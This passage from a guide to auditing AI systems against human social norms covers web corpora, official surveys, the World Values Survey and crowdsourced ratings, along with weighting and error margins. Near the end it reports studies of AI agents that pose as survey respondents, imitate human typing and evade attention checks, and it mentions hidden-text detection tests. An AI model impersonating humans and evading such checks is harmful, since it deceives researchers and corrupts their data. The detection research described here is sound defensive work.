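People who write online are not a representative sample of the population. Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3% of the pages they sampled from C4 were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the US, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to the author's. Forums have a similar problem. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* that the cultural background of Reddit's users is unknown and that Americans usually dominate its discussions.

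An auditor can see uneven authorship by splitting the count by source. Dodge and colleagues compared the words around "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4 and found that the share of positive words was 7.5 points higher for "Jewish". The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. If an item's share varies this much between sources, the overall result depends on the mix of sources in the corpus.

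Where the auditor knows which group each author belongs to, weighting can restore the population's proportions:

$$r = \sum_g \pi_g\, r_g$$

Here $\pi_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population and $r_g$ is the share of "yes" among its passages. Suppose the town's forum has 300 passages about shoes from residents under 40, of which 40% are "yes", and 100 from older residents, of which 80% are "yes". The raw share of "yes" is 50%, but if each group makes up half of the town, the weighted share is 60%.

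Weighting cannot recover the views of a group that wrote nothing, and it assumes that the members who post think like those who don't. Web text also often lacks author details, and Dodge and colleagues consider guessing an individual's identity ethically questionable. Grouping text by national domain or local forum is safer but cruder.

Filters can make the imbalance worse. C4's developers removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Using a dialect model, Dodge and colleagues estimated that this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 31% of the excluded documents they sampled were in clusters of largely sexual content. Others concerned medicine, law and politics. The filter was also especially likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation.

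A filter for general usefulness can have a similar effect on norms. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) rates documents from "highly localized" to "completely universal", and 72% of the completely universal ones were reference or educational material. Keeping only the completely universal documents would remove the local news and accounts of local customs that show manners. Auditors can detect the damage by comparing the filter's removal rates across items and dialects. They can limit it by starting from the unfiltered crawl and removing only what distorts the count, such as duplicates and spam.

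### Machine-written text and circularity

Some of the text no longer comes from people. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year from January 2019 to February 2023, by 4.6 points a year until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These rates imply a share of roughly one in ten at the start of 2025.

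Machine-written passages pull the reference towards the systems under audit. If a fraction $m$ of the passages on an item comes from systems that answer like the audited one, the measured difference is

$$p - \big[(1-m)\,r + m\,p\big] = (1-m)(p-r),$$

where $p$ is the system's share and $r$ the share among human writers. With $m = 0.25$, a true difference of 0.3 shrinks to 0.225. The fraction for a given item could be well above or below the figure for the whole web, so the auditor should run a detector on the passages actually counted. A warning sign is a share that drifts towards the systems' answers in successive crawls while older pages on the same sites show no change.

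The simplest way to limit model-written text in the reference is to use a web snapshot from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web. The snapshot still needs checking, since C4 contained machine-translated patents in 2019. It will also miss later changes in norms. A page's date can be hard to establish. Dodge and colleagues used the date the Internet Archive first indexed each page, but the archive had indexed only about 65% of them.

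Another drawback of old text is that the audited system has probably learned from it. Bommasani and Liang found that text sampled from GPT-2, an early language model, was only marginally less gender-biased than its training data. We should therefore expect a small difference between a system and its training text, and such a difference is weak evidence that the system matches people. If the text exaggerates lateness, a system that repeats the exaggeration will appear unbiased. A large difference is still informative, because it shows that something other than the counted text shaped the answers. The comparison is also sound when the auditor wants to measure how far a system has moved from its training data.

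An auditor can check for this circularity by searching the training corpus, if the developer has published it, for the source passages, or by testing whether the system can complete them word for word. Another sign of circularity is that the system matches the reference much better on passages from before its training than on comparable later ones. The problem is worse when the reference comes from a language model. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) extracts cultural knowledge from models instead of web pages. Such a collection can show what a model contains, but using it as the reference would compare one model with another. To avoid the same circularity, the audited system should not classify the passages.

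No choice of date avoids both machine writing and overlap with the training data. Text from before 2022 is almost free of machine writing but is likely to be in the training data, while text from after a system's training contains much more machine writing. *Reading the Room* (2026) avoids the overlap by testing models on invented norms. This works for studying how models learn norms, but it cannot supply a reference because no real population holds those norms.

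Material that never circulated as text is more promising. Kostiuk and colleagues transcribed 347 episodes of a Danish radio programme in which guests, usually three, advise listeners on personal dilemmas, and extracted 3,023 dilemmas and the solutions the guests recommended or rejected. They chose the programme partly because recordings are less likely than web pages to be in training data. The programme has kept the same format since 2003, so an auditor could also compare years. However, the editors may prefer entertaining dilemmas, and guests may avoid controversial opinions on air. Three guests are also too few to give a distribution for any one dilemma, so such recordings are better for checking a web-based reference than for replacing it.

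## Building the reference from official statistics and surveys

A survey organisation draws a random sample of the population, so it also reaches people who choose not to post on a town's forum, and it can estimate how far off its results may be. Governments and research institutes have already paid for many such surveys, so an auditor can often download a reference for free.

Labour statistics and administrative records, such as payrolls and professional registers, cover behaviour and outcomes, for example how many engineers are women, and can supply a descriptive norm. Attitude surveys cover what people say they believe or approve of, for example whether men should have more right to a job than women, and can supply an injunctive norm. Most labour statistics by occupation also come from interviews. The US figures come from the Current Population Survey, for which the Census Bureau questions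 a sample of households every month, so they have sampling errors and missing answers just as attitude surveys do.

### From occupation counts to shares

An auditor who uses labour statistics first matches each item to an official category and publishes the match, as Gadhia and colleagues did for their 15 occupations. The next step is to check what the percentages are percentages of. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics table for 2024, the figure for women in management, professional and related occupations is 48.7%. That is the share of employed women who hold such jobs. A reference needs women's share of the jobs, which the auditor has to compute from the counts (in thousands):

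$$\frac{0.487 \times 76{,}033}{0.487 \times 76{,}033 + 0.395 \times 85{,}313} = \frac{37{,}028}{70{,}727} \approx 52.4\%$$

Here 76,033 and 85,313 are the numbers of employed women and men, and 39.5% is the corresponding figure for men. Copying 48.7% into the audit would understate women's share in the reference by almost four points.

Estimates for narrow categories and small areas have large sampling errors. ArcticStat's *SEX BY OCCUPATION FOR THE CIVILIAN EMPLOYED POPULATION 16 YEARS AND OVER* (2026) reproduces a local table from the 2024 American Community Survey that counts 1,706 physicians and surgeons, with a margin of error of 849. A gender split based on such counts would be nearly worthless. To reduce the error, the auditor can merge occupations, pool several years or use a larger area, but should always keep the margin of error next to the share.

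Official series can also jump for reasons unrelated to the labour market. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*, women held 46.8% of US jobs in the third quarter of 2025 and 47.4% a year later, a plausible change. White workers' share fell from 75.7% to 73.1% over the same period, which is fast for a workforce of 163 million. Part of that drop may come from the new population estimates that the bureau planned to introduce with its February 2026 figures. If an audit of race in generated pictures switched from the earlier figure to the later one, the system would appear "whiter" by the same amount, even if the pictures had not changed.

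### Weighting the answers

Some groups answer surveys more readily than others. Suppose that a town council asks a random sample of residents whether a dinner guest must arrive exactly on time. It gets 500 replies, 100 from people under 40 and 400 from older people, although each group makes up half of the town. Each reply then gets a *weight*, which is its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the replies. The weight is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the younger group and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the older one.

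| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Raw total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.5 | 0.625 | | |
| Yes | 30 | 240 | 270 | 225 |
| No | 60 | 120 | 180 | 225 |
| Don't know | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

The weighted share of "yes" among people who chose an answer is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{30 \times 2.5 + 240 \times 0.625}{90 \times 2.5 + 360 \times 0.625} = \frac{225}{450} = 0.5,$$

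where $w_i$ is respondent $i$'s weight and $x_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Without weights the share would be 270/450 = 0.6. The assistant answered "yes" 30% of the time, so skipping the weights would turn a difference of −20 points into one of −30.

Large surveys supply weights in a column of the data file, so auditors rarely have to calculate them. Auditors still have to remember to use the weights and decide how to combine populations. An average over many countries might weight countries equally, so that Andorra counts as much as China, or weight them by population.

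"Don't know" is a real answer, whereas a blank can mean that the respondent refused or was never asked. Dropping the undecided, as above, assumes that they would have split like everyone else. Depending on how they would have answered, the share saying "yes" could be anywhere from 45% to 55%. When the system can also decline to choose, it makes more sense to keep "don't know" as a third answer, which gives a reference of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). The auditor should treat the system's refusals and the residents' "don't knows" the same way.

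Weights make the estimate less precise, because a few people now count for a lot. A common approximation replaces the number of respondents with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the 450 people who said yes or no, this comes to 288. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 288} \approx 0.029$, and a 95% interval runs from about 44% to 56%. Surveys that interview many people in the same village need a still wider interval, since neighbours tend to give similar answers. Asking the assistant the question ten thousand times would not narrow the interval, so the rest of the audit has to account for the standard error of the reference share.

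### The World Values Survey

Auditors of language models most often take their attitude data from the World Values Survey, an academic programme that has asked people about politics, religion, family and morality since 1981. Its seventh wave, dated 2017 to 2022, has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. (GESIS is the German archive that holds the data of a sister programme, the European Values Study.)

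Countries in the same survey wave can be surveyed years apart. The American interviews took place in April and May 2017, the British ones between March and September 2022, and the Indian ones in June and July 2023, after the wave had nominally ended. Methods also varied. Egyptians answered an interviewer in person, Japanese respondents filled in a postal form, and Canadians answered online. If a model's answers are closer to those of one of these countries than to those of another, the year or the method could be part of the reason.

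The data file has also changed. The European Values Study reports that a final update in April 2024 added India and Uzbekistan, so two studies using "wave 7" may cover different countries. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) uses version 5.0 of the file, while other recent work uses 6.0. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes wave 7 as having 153,716 respondents in 80 countries, which is much closer to the size of the combined European and world file (156,658 respondents) than to that of wave 7 alone. An auditor can prevent this confusion by recording the file's full name, version number and permanent identifier.

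Wave 8 of the World Values Survey began in Canada and Thailand in January 2024, and the organizers hope to cover more than 80 countries (World Values Survey, 2025). The survey's news page listed no public release of wave 8 data as of May 2026, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), from July, still treats 2017–2022 as the latest wave. An American reference built from this survey therefore uses data more than nine years old.

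The European Values Study is also collecting new data. Its *Survey 2026* page lists fieldwork in December 2025 for the first country and during 2026 for others. The UK is running both surveys in 2026, with about 5,500 respondents for the questions they share, and results are due early in 2027, according to King's College London's *Major new project to investigate how values are shifting across Europe* (2026). Under the two programmes' 2023 cooperation agreement, the main wave 8 file will leave out European countries, and the joint file will contain only the questions common to both surveys. An auditor who wants to compare Poland with Brazil should therefore choose from those common questions.

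### Turning surveys into benchmarks

National panels cover one country in more detail. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asks its American Trends Panel about science, politics and personal relationships. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues turned nearly 1,500 of these questions into OpinionQA, a dataset for comparing language models with the US public and with 60 groups within it. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) describes how they tested nine models. They measured how close each model's answers are to each group's, whether the answers move closer when the model is asked to respond as a member of the group, and whether they are closest to the same groups across topics. The models poorly represented people over 65, Mormons and the widowed, among other groups.

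The first of these measures has become a standard. For a question with $N$ ordered options, let $F(k)$ and $G(k)$ be the shares of the model's and the public's answers that fall on option $k$ or below. The alignment score is

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left|F(k) - G(k)\right|,$$

averaged over questions. The sum is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement along the scale that would turn one distribution into the other. It treats "agree" as closer to "strongly agree" than to "disagree". With two options, the score is simply 1 minus the size of the signed difference, so the town's assistant would get 0.7 on shoes, 0.8 on punctuality and 0.75 overall. Like other distances, the score hides the fact that the two errors go in opposite directions.

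A system can also score high without containing any information about the public. If the public splits (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1) over four options, a system that spreads its answers evenly scores 0.90. As with the descriptive scores of Touileb and colleagues, a score of 0.9 therefore means little without a baseline such as this even spread.

GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the approach to many countries with questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. When they tested Claude, translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

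The developers of OpinionQA warn against using it as a target to optimise, a warning that fits the status quo objection.

### Religion in twelve Asian countries and territories

In their audit *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) built references from three Pew surveys on religion and society in India, East Asia, and South and Southeast Asia. They applied Pew's weights and compared the weighted results with the probabilities models gave to each answer option. Pew had interviewed people in local languages but published the questions only in English, so the researchers paid translators to translate them back. The translators agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.82), but the wording given to the models may still differ from the wording used in the interviews.

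GPT-4o mini scored 95.2% on questions that didn't mention religion and 90.2% on questions that did. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 94.6% to 89.9%. The paper concludes that models consistently misrepresent religious views.

The paper's figures support this less clearly than its abstract suggests. When Shankar and colleagues divided the questions more finely, GPT-4o mini did worse on demographic questions (88.8%) than on religious ones, and Gemini did slightly worse on a residual group of non-religious questions (89.5%). They also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which ignore the order of the options, and Gemini was slightly closer to the public on religion than on other subjects by both measures. Because the five-point gap changes direction with the choice of measure, it is weak evidence of a special problem with religion.

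Prompting in the local language reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the three open models whose results the paper lists. The largest drop was from 0.47 to 0.32, for Gemma 3 with Sinhala prompts in Sri Lanka. The Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47.

### Sixty-six countries and three periods

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used wave 7 to study which countries, languages and periods models resemble. They removed questions about facts or personal experience, which left 144 of the 259 questions. They showed eight models five examples of the answer format, then asked each model what percentage it would assign to each option. Their formula for the human distribution counts respondents without weighting them.

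GPT-5 had the highest average alignment over the 66 countries, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Liu, Kaneko and Chu also scored the average human distribution against each country, a more demanding baseline than evenly spread answers. DeepSeek-R1 matched most countries less well than this average did. Its scores for its six closest countries were also nearly the same, although those countries differ from each other. They take this as a sign that the model's answers reflect a cross-country average and are not sensitive to particular countries.

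The language test covered ten countries where the survey had used only one language, eight languages in all. Switching the prompt from English to the survey's language improved alignment in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average over the eight models rose from 0.812 to 0.837. Asking a model in English to answer as a Chinese person had almost the same effect (0.836), and doing both raised the score to 0.859. The contrast with the earlier GlobalOpinionQA result may come from newer models, or from asking for percentages instead of reading the model's internal probabilities.

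The comparison over time used 75 questions common to waves 5 (2005–2009), 6 (2010–2014) and 7. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were both closest to wave 7. The researchers included only countries where the model's fit was within 0.02 of the average human distribution's fit. The finding that models reflect recent opinion therefore applies to the countries they fit best, and may not hold for Egypt or Myanmar.

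### What surveys miss

International surveys contain little about everyday manners, such as customs about shoes and punctuality. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) lists World Values Survey topics that include private banks, the International Monetary Fund, immigration and terrorism. National teams may add up to 40 questions of their own in wave 8, so an auditor could ask them to include some on manners before fieldwork starts.

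Survey data are updated slowly. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) puts the interval between waves at five to ten years, and preparing the data takes more time. The International Social Survey Programme, which *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses as a second source to check its results, runs a module on a different subject each year. Its 2025 module, on work, will not be available in final form until August 2027, according to GESIS's *ISSP 2025*.

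The languages a survey is offered in limit who can take part. The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into languages that at least 15% of a country's population speak as a first language. The Indian interviews were all in Hindi, so the "Indian" reference omits anyone who could not answer in Hindi. Records of the interview language can also conflict. GESIS lists Swahili as the only language of the Kenyan interviews, but *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* groups Kenya with the English-speaking countries. Auditors who want to prompt a system in the respondents' language should check the data file.

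People may also give the answer they think is acceptable, especially to an interviewer in person. Bursztyn and colleagues found hardly any such effect for Saudi men's views on women working, but that result covers one question in one country. A system that gives franker answers than people gave their interviewer would look biased when compared with a reference distorted in this way. For sensitive subjects, an auditor can look for a survey that let people answer in private, or run a small anonymous check like the one in Saudi Arabia.

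National averages hide differences within a country, and a standard sample often has too few people from smaller groups to reveal them. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, explains that the British team had to raise extra money in 2022 to interview enough people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to report on each separately. A typical national sample of a little over 1,000 people includes only about 50 from a group that makes up 5% of the population, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

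### Falling response rates and a missing month

The Current Population Survey, the source of most US references for gender and occupation, has no interviews for October 2025 because the government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November. It was the first time the government had published no unemployment rate for a month, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Erika McEntarfer, whom President Trump had dismissed as head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics earlier that year after a weak jobs report, saw nothing suspicious in the gap. Fortune (2025) quoted her explaining that employers can supply payroll records later, but households cannot be interviewed retrospectively.

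The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports that 64.0% of households responded when interviewing resumed in November, the lowest rate in the history of the series. The average over the previous 12 months had been 68.4%. Because of the shutdown, there are no estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025, and the annual averages for that year cover 11 months. The bureau considers them not strictly comparable with those of other years. Gadhia and colleagues used the 2025 averages as their reference.

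The missing October data should make very little difference for this purpose, because the share of nurses who are women barely changes between September and November. Low response is a more lasting problem, because weighting cannot supply the views of people who do not respond, just as it cannot supply the views of people who do not post on forums.

### Questions the system may already know

Survey results are easy to find online. The World Values Survey's data are free to download and, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page, have been used in more than 4,000 publications. A language model has probably been trained on many of the questions together with the percentage of people who chose each answer. This is a particular concern when auditors ask a model to write out percentages, as Liu, Kaneko and Chu did, because the model might reproduce a published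 table. Its score would then measure its recall of the survey, and it might answer quite differently when a user asks for advice on the same subject.

One check is to ask the model about the same subjects as a user would, without survey wording or answer options, and see whether its leaning stays the same. A stronger check uses unpublished results. Wave 8 offers a rare chance to do this because its national teams get the data before the public does. An auditor working with one of those teams could record a system's answers now and compare them with the new distributions before those distributions can enter any training data.

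## Building the reference from crowdsourced judgements

International surveys rarely ask about shoes or punctuality, and a system may have seen their results in training. An auditor can avoid both problems, and control the wording of every question, by writing new questions and paying people to answer them. Platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) connect researchers with people who do short online tasks for money. These people chose to sign up, so they represent a population less reliably than a random sample does.

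### Collecting the answers

The ratings that Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* are a good example to follow. In January 2023, 555 Americans on Prolific used a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate) to rate behaviours such as laughing or reading in situations such as a job interview or a bus ride. Pairing 37 behaviours with 15 situations gave 555 scenarios. Each person rated only 50, to prevent fatigue, and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

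Before recruiting anyone, the auditor decides who may answer and sets quotas, which reserve a number of places for each group. The American study aimed for a balance of gender, age, political ideology and education. Quotas balance only the traits the auditor chooses. If people who do paid online tasks are more relaxed about manners than others of the same age and education, neither quotas nor survey weights will correct the difference. A small town may have too few platform members to fill any quota, so the council would have to recruit residents itself, perhaps by letter.

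Each item should name both the behaviour and the situation. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) gives the example of arriving five minutes late, which is worse at a funeral than when meeting friends at a bar. An item that names both can still be ambiguous. The Americans gave "read in church" an average of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the model treated reading as a private activity that might disrupt the service. If so, much of the gap comes from the wording rather than from a difference over norms. In a pilot, the auditor can ask a few dozen people what they pictured and rewrite any item they understood differently.

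The auditor should pay participants for the time the task takes and write the rules for excluding answers before seeing any. Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, used checks that suit this work. They asked participants which of four statements described the task, reversed the order of the answer scale in the last of three stories, and then asked what time a clock in that story had shown. They also left the bonus out of the invitation so that it couldn't affect who signed up.

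The auditor should keep every individual answer, along with the respondent's group and an anonymous identifier. A majority label is "yes" whether 51% or 99% of respondents said yes, so no one can recover the shares from it later.

The number of raters determines the sampling error. For a share $p$ and $n$ independent raters, the 95% margin is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a share of 50%, 100 raters give a margin of about 10 percentage points and 400 give about 5, so halving the margin takes four times as many people. With 40 raters the margin is 15 points, which is too wide for an audit that compares shares. Forty raters were enough for the American study, which needed average ratings (the median standard error was 0.32 on the ten-point scale). The raters also have to be different people who can't see each other's answers, so ten workers who each answer ten times do not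 count as 100 raters.

### How the question changes the answer

Asking people "Do you approve?" measures their personal opinions. The shares who answer yes and no can serve directly as the reference distribution for an injunctive norm.

Asking people "How many others approve?" measures perceived approval, and their guesses lean towards their own view. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes a study in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half said they would, and they predicted that 61% of other students would too. Those who refused predicted 30%. Asking about other people therefore does not compensate for an unbalanced crowd, because a crowd with too many people who hold one view will also overestimate how many others share it.

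In Krupka and Weber's method, now widely used in economics, respondents read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn money if their rating matches other people's, so they have a reason to report what they think the group would say instead of their own opinion. The task is meant to reveal social norms, which Krupka and Weber define as collective perceptions of what is appropriate. Ratings from one group of people predicted how a different group would share money in experiments, which is evidence that the task does reveal these norms.

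Paying people to match the most common answer can lead them to hide their own opinions, which can distort an audit. Suppose the council offers residents £1 for matching the most common answer to whether a guest should take off their shoes. One resident thinks "no" but believes there is a 70% chance that "yes" is the most common answer. Answering "yes" earns her 70p on average and answering "no" earns 30p, so she answers "yes". If the 40% of residents who think "no" all reason this way, the task records 100% "yes". The assistant, which says "yes" 90% of the time, would then look 10 points too lenient instead of 30 points too strict. An auditor should not use the shares from a matching task as shares of opinion, because they show how well people can identify the most common answer.

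The task can also be tied to a particular group. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied tipping and punctuality, whose norms differ between countries. They asked people born in the US and elsewhere to match their ratings with those of a random participant from the same university, or of one chosen by birthplace. An auditor can likewise ask newcomers to match the ratings of long-standing residents, to test whether the newcomers know the local norm.

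People might coordinate on something other than the norm, such as an answer that stands out on the page. *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms* (2020) reports that the method remains reliable as long as people have clear expectations about what is appropriate. The method is therefore least reliable for items on which a population has no settled view.

Whether a matching bonus improves the answers depends on the item. In an experiment with 1,105 participants, Fallucchi and colleagues found that paying £1 per match did not significantly increase time spent, attention or understanding. König-Kersting (2025), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, found that unpaid questions about people's own and others' views gave much the same results where beliefs and norms agreed. But payment made a large difference when respondents had something to gain. In a separate experiment, Fallucchi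 and colleagues asked people to judge a pay rule for a task they had done themselves. Those who would profit from the rule rated it as more appropriate than those who would lose by it, but this gap disappeared when the matching bonus was offered. A council that asks landlords about norms for landlords should expect similarly self-interested answers if it offers no bonus.

Peer prediction is an alternative that rewards honesty about one's own view. In the best-known version, Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The score for choosing answer $k$ is

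$$\ln\frac{x_k}{\bar y_k},$$

where $x_k$ is the share of people who chose $k$ and $\bar y_k$ is the (geometric) average of the predicted shares. A second score rewards accurate predictions. If residents predict 25% "no" on average and 40% say "no", that answer scores $\ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47$. "Yes" scores $\ln(0.60/0.75) = -0.22$.

Residents don't know these figures when they answer. The "Repent" study found that people who hold a view expect it to be more common than others do, so their own answer looks like the best choice. In theory, this gives residents a reason to answer honestly when the group is large, the others are honest and everyone starts from the same background beliefs. In practice, most respondents will have to trust that honesty is in their interest.

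McCoy and Prelec also use the predictions to choose a correct answer, by picking the one that is more popular than people predicted. That rule suits factual questions where a well-informed minority may be right, as in their example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. On the shoes question, it would pick "no", which most residents reject. For a consensus reference, the auditor can use peer prediction as an incentive but should still use the plain shares as the reference.

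### Two large collections of American norms

An auditor might want to download existing crowdsourced norms instead of paying for new ones. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 "rules of thumb", such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers wrote them in response to 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories. Other workers then gave each rule several labels, including an estimate of what portion of people probably agree with it: under 1%, 5–25%, about 50%, 75–90% or over 90%.

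Only 137 people did all this work, after a paid qualification test and a manual review of their first rules. Of these, 89% identified as white and 55% were women. Most rules have a single annotator, which is too few for a distribution, but 50 people labelled each of 400 rules. In that subset, women and people in urban areas tended to predict more agreement than others. The effects were small, but they show that the make-up of the crowd influences the answers even when the question is about what other people think.

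In *NORMBANK*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave MTurk workers in the United States a setting and a behaviour, such as drinking coffee in a café, and asked when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. (A customer may drink coffee there, but a barista on duty should not.) Workers had to pass a test and a trial round with personal feedback, and their median pay was $30 an hour. They produced 155,000 norms.

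Even with this much care, when other people checked a sample of the situations, they judged only 55% fully correct by majority vote. Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. One worker marked honouring one's ancestors as normal at Cambodian New Year, and another, apparently unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected. The labels also combine two kinds of norm, since "expected" covers both what duty requires and what is very likely to happen. Neither collection can serve as a reference as it stands, but both are useful sources of items for a new crowd to judge.

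### Eleven models and 100 annotators

In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared 11 language models with the 100 people who had labelled those 400 rules. They asked each model the same question about how many people agree, numbered the five options from 0 to 4, and measured the distance between the model's option and the one people chose most often. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the design is still useful for later audits.

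The study's main finding is that the models were closest to younger and better-off annotators. Nine models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and two to those in their thirties. The income pattern is weaker. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to those earning under $30,000. Galarnyk and colleagues name the closest group for each model without giving a margin of error, and some groups in a crowd of 100 are bound to be small.

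The human answers also varied so much that there was little consensus to match. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was −0.032 for the annotators. Alpha can be low even when nearly everyone picks the same few options, so this doesn't prove that people disagreed about every rule. Reducing 50 answers to the most common one hides this variation, because a model that picks "75–90%" gets a perfect score whether 20 people or all 50 chose that option.

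Adding descriptions of the options to the plain question raised the average distance for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 0.8 to about 2.5.

### One person's distance as a yardstick

Suppose a system's ratings are 0.68 points from the crowd's average on a scale from 0 to 9. Whether that is large depends on how far ordinary members of the population are from the average, so Strimling and colleagues calculated the same distance for each of the 555 people. The standard errors in their data imply that a typical person was about 1.6 points away.

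The researchers asked four models to estimate the average American rating for each scenario, five times per scenario.

| Model | Average distance from the crowd's mean | Share of people who were further away |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

These 2025 models are no longer the latest, but the result shows that text contains a great deal of information about everyday norms. It doesn't show that the models know the norms better than 98% of Americans do, because the models predicted an average while the people gave their own ratings. Someone who knows exactly how much others object to phones at dinner, but personally doesn't mind them, will give a rating far from the mean. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely a report of a shared norm, but they agree that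 a future study should give people the prediction task too.

In an audit, comparing the system's distance from the average rating with individual residents' distances is most useful when the system also gives its own judgement. The comparison then shows whether the system would be an unusual resident. The auditor should use the same items for both and measure each person's distance from the average of everyone else, since a person's own rating pulls the average towards it. A distance within the human range can still matter, because an assistant may give the same strict advice to every newcomer, while an unusually strict resident advises a few friends.

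Models can also rank differently by distance than by correlation. GPT-5's predictions correlated more strongly with the human averages than GPT-4.5's did, but were further from them on average.

An auditor who used one model's predicted consensus as the reference for another, perhaps to save the cost of crowdsourcing, would miss the errors the two models share. The four models' errors were correlated, at between 0.29 and 0.60 for each pair. For instance, all four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did.

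### Errors that more raters do not fix

With 10,000 raters the sampling margin shrinks to one percentage point, but if the raters come from the wrong population, the result is a precise estimate of the wrong share. Careless answers also bias the estimate, most of all where consensus is strongest. If 10% of raters click "yes" or "no" at random, a true share of 60% becomes 59%, but a share of 98% becomes about 93%.

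Answers written by AI pull the reference towards the systems being audited, just as machine-written web pages do. If 15% of the answers about shoes came from programs that answer like the assistant, the assistant's difference from the reference would shrink from 30 points to 25.5.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that such programs are feasible with an AI agent that takes on a persona, remembers its earlier answers and imitates human typing and mouse movements. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which were designed to catch careless humans.

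This showed what an agent can do in a survey, but not how many agents take part in real ones. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that there are three separate problems: a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that someone sends to a survey, and an agent that maintains its own account on a platform. The last is much harder, because platforms check identities and track behaviour over time. One of the critics works for Prolific and another has advised it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objected that outsiders could not verify the company's detection tool.

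The most informative evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (October 2026). They first tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught many agents and almost no humans. One detected inhuman typing patterns, and others hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. They then ran the survey on seven platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each.

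| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not significantly different from that of the people tested in person. Some of the failures elsewhere may have come from people who looked up answers or pasted text. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that evaded the ones it attempted, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1. That loss will become less of a deterrent as AI gets cheaper.

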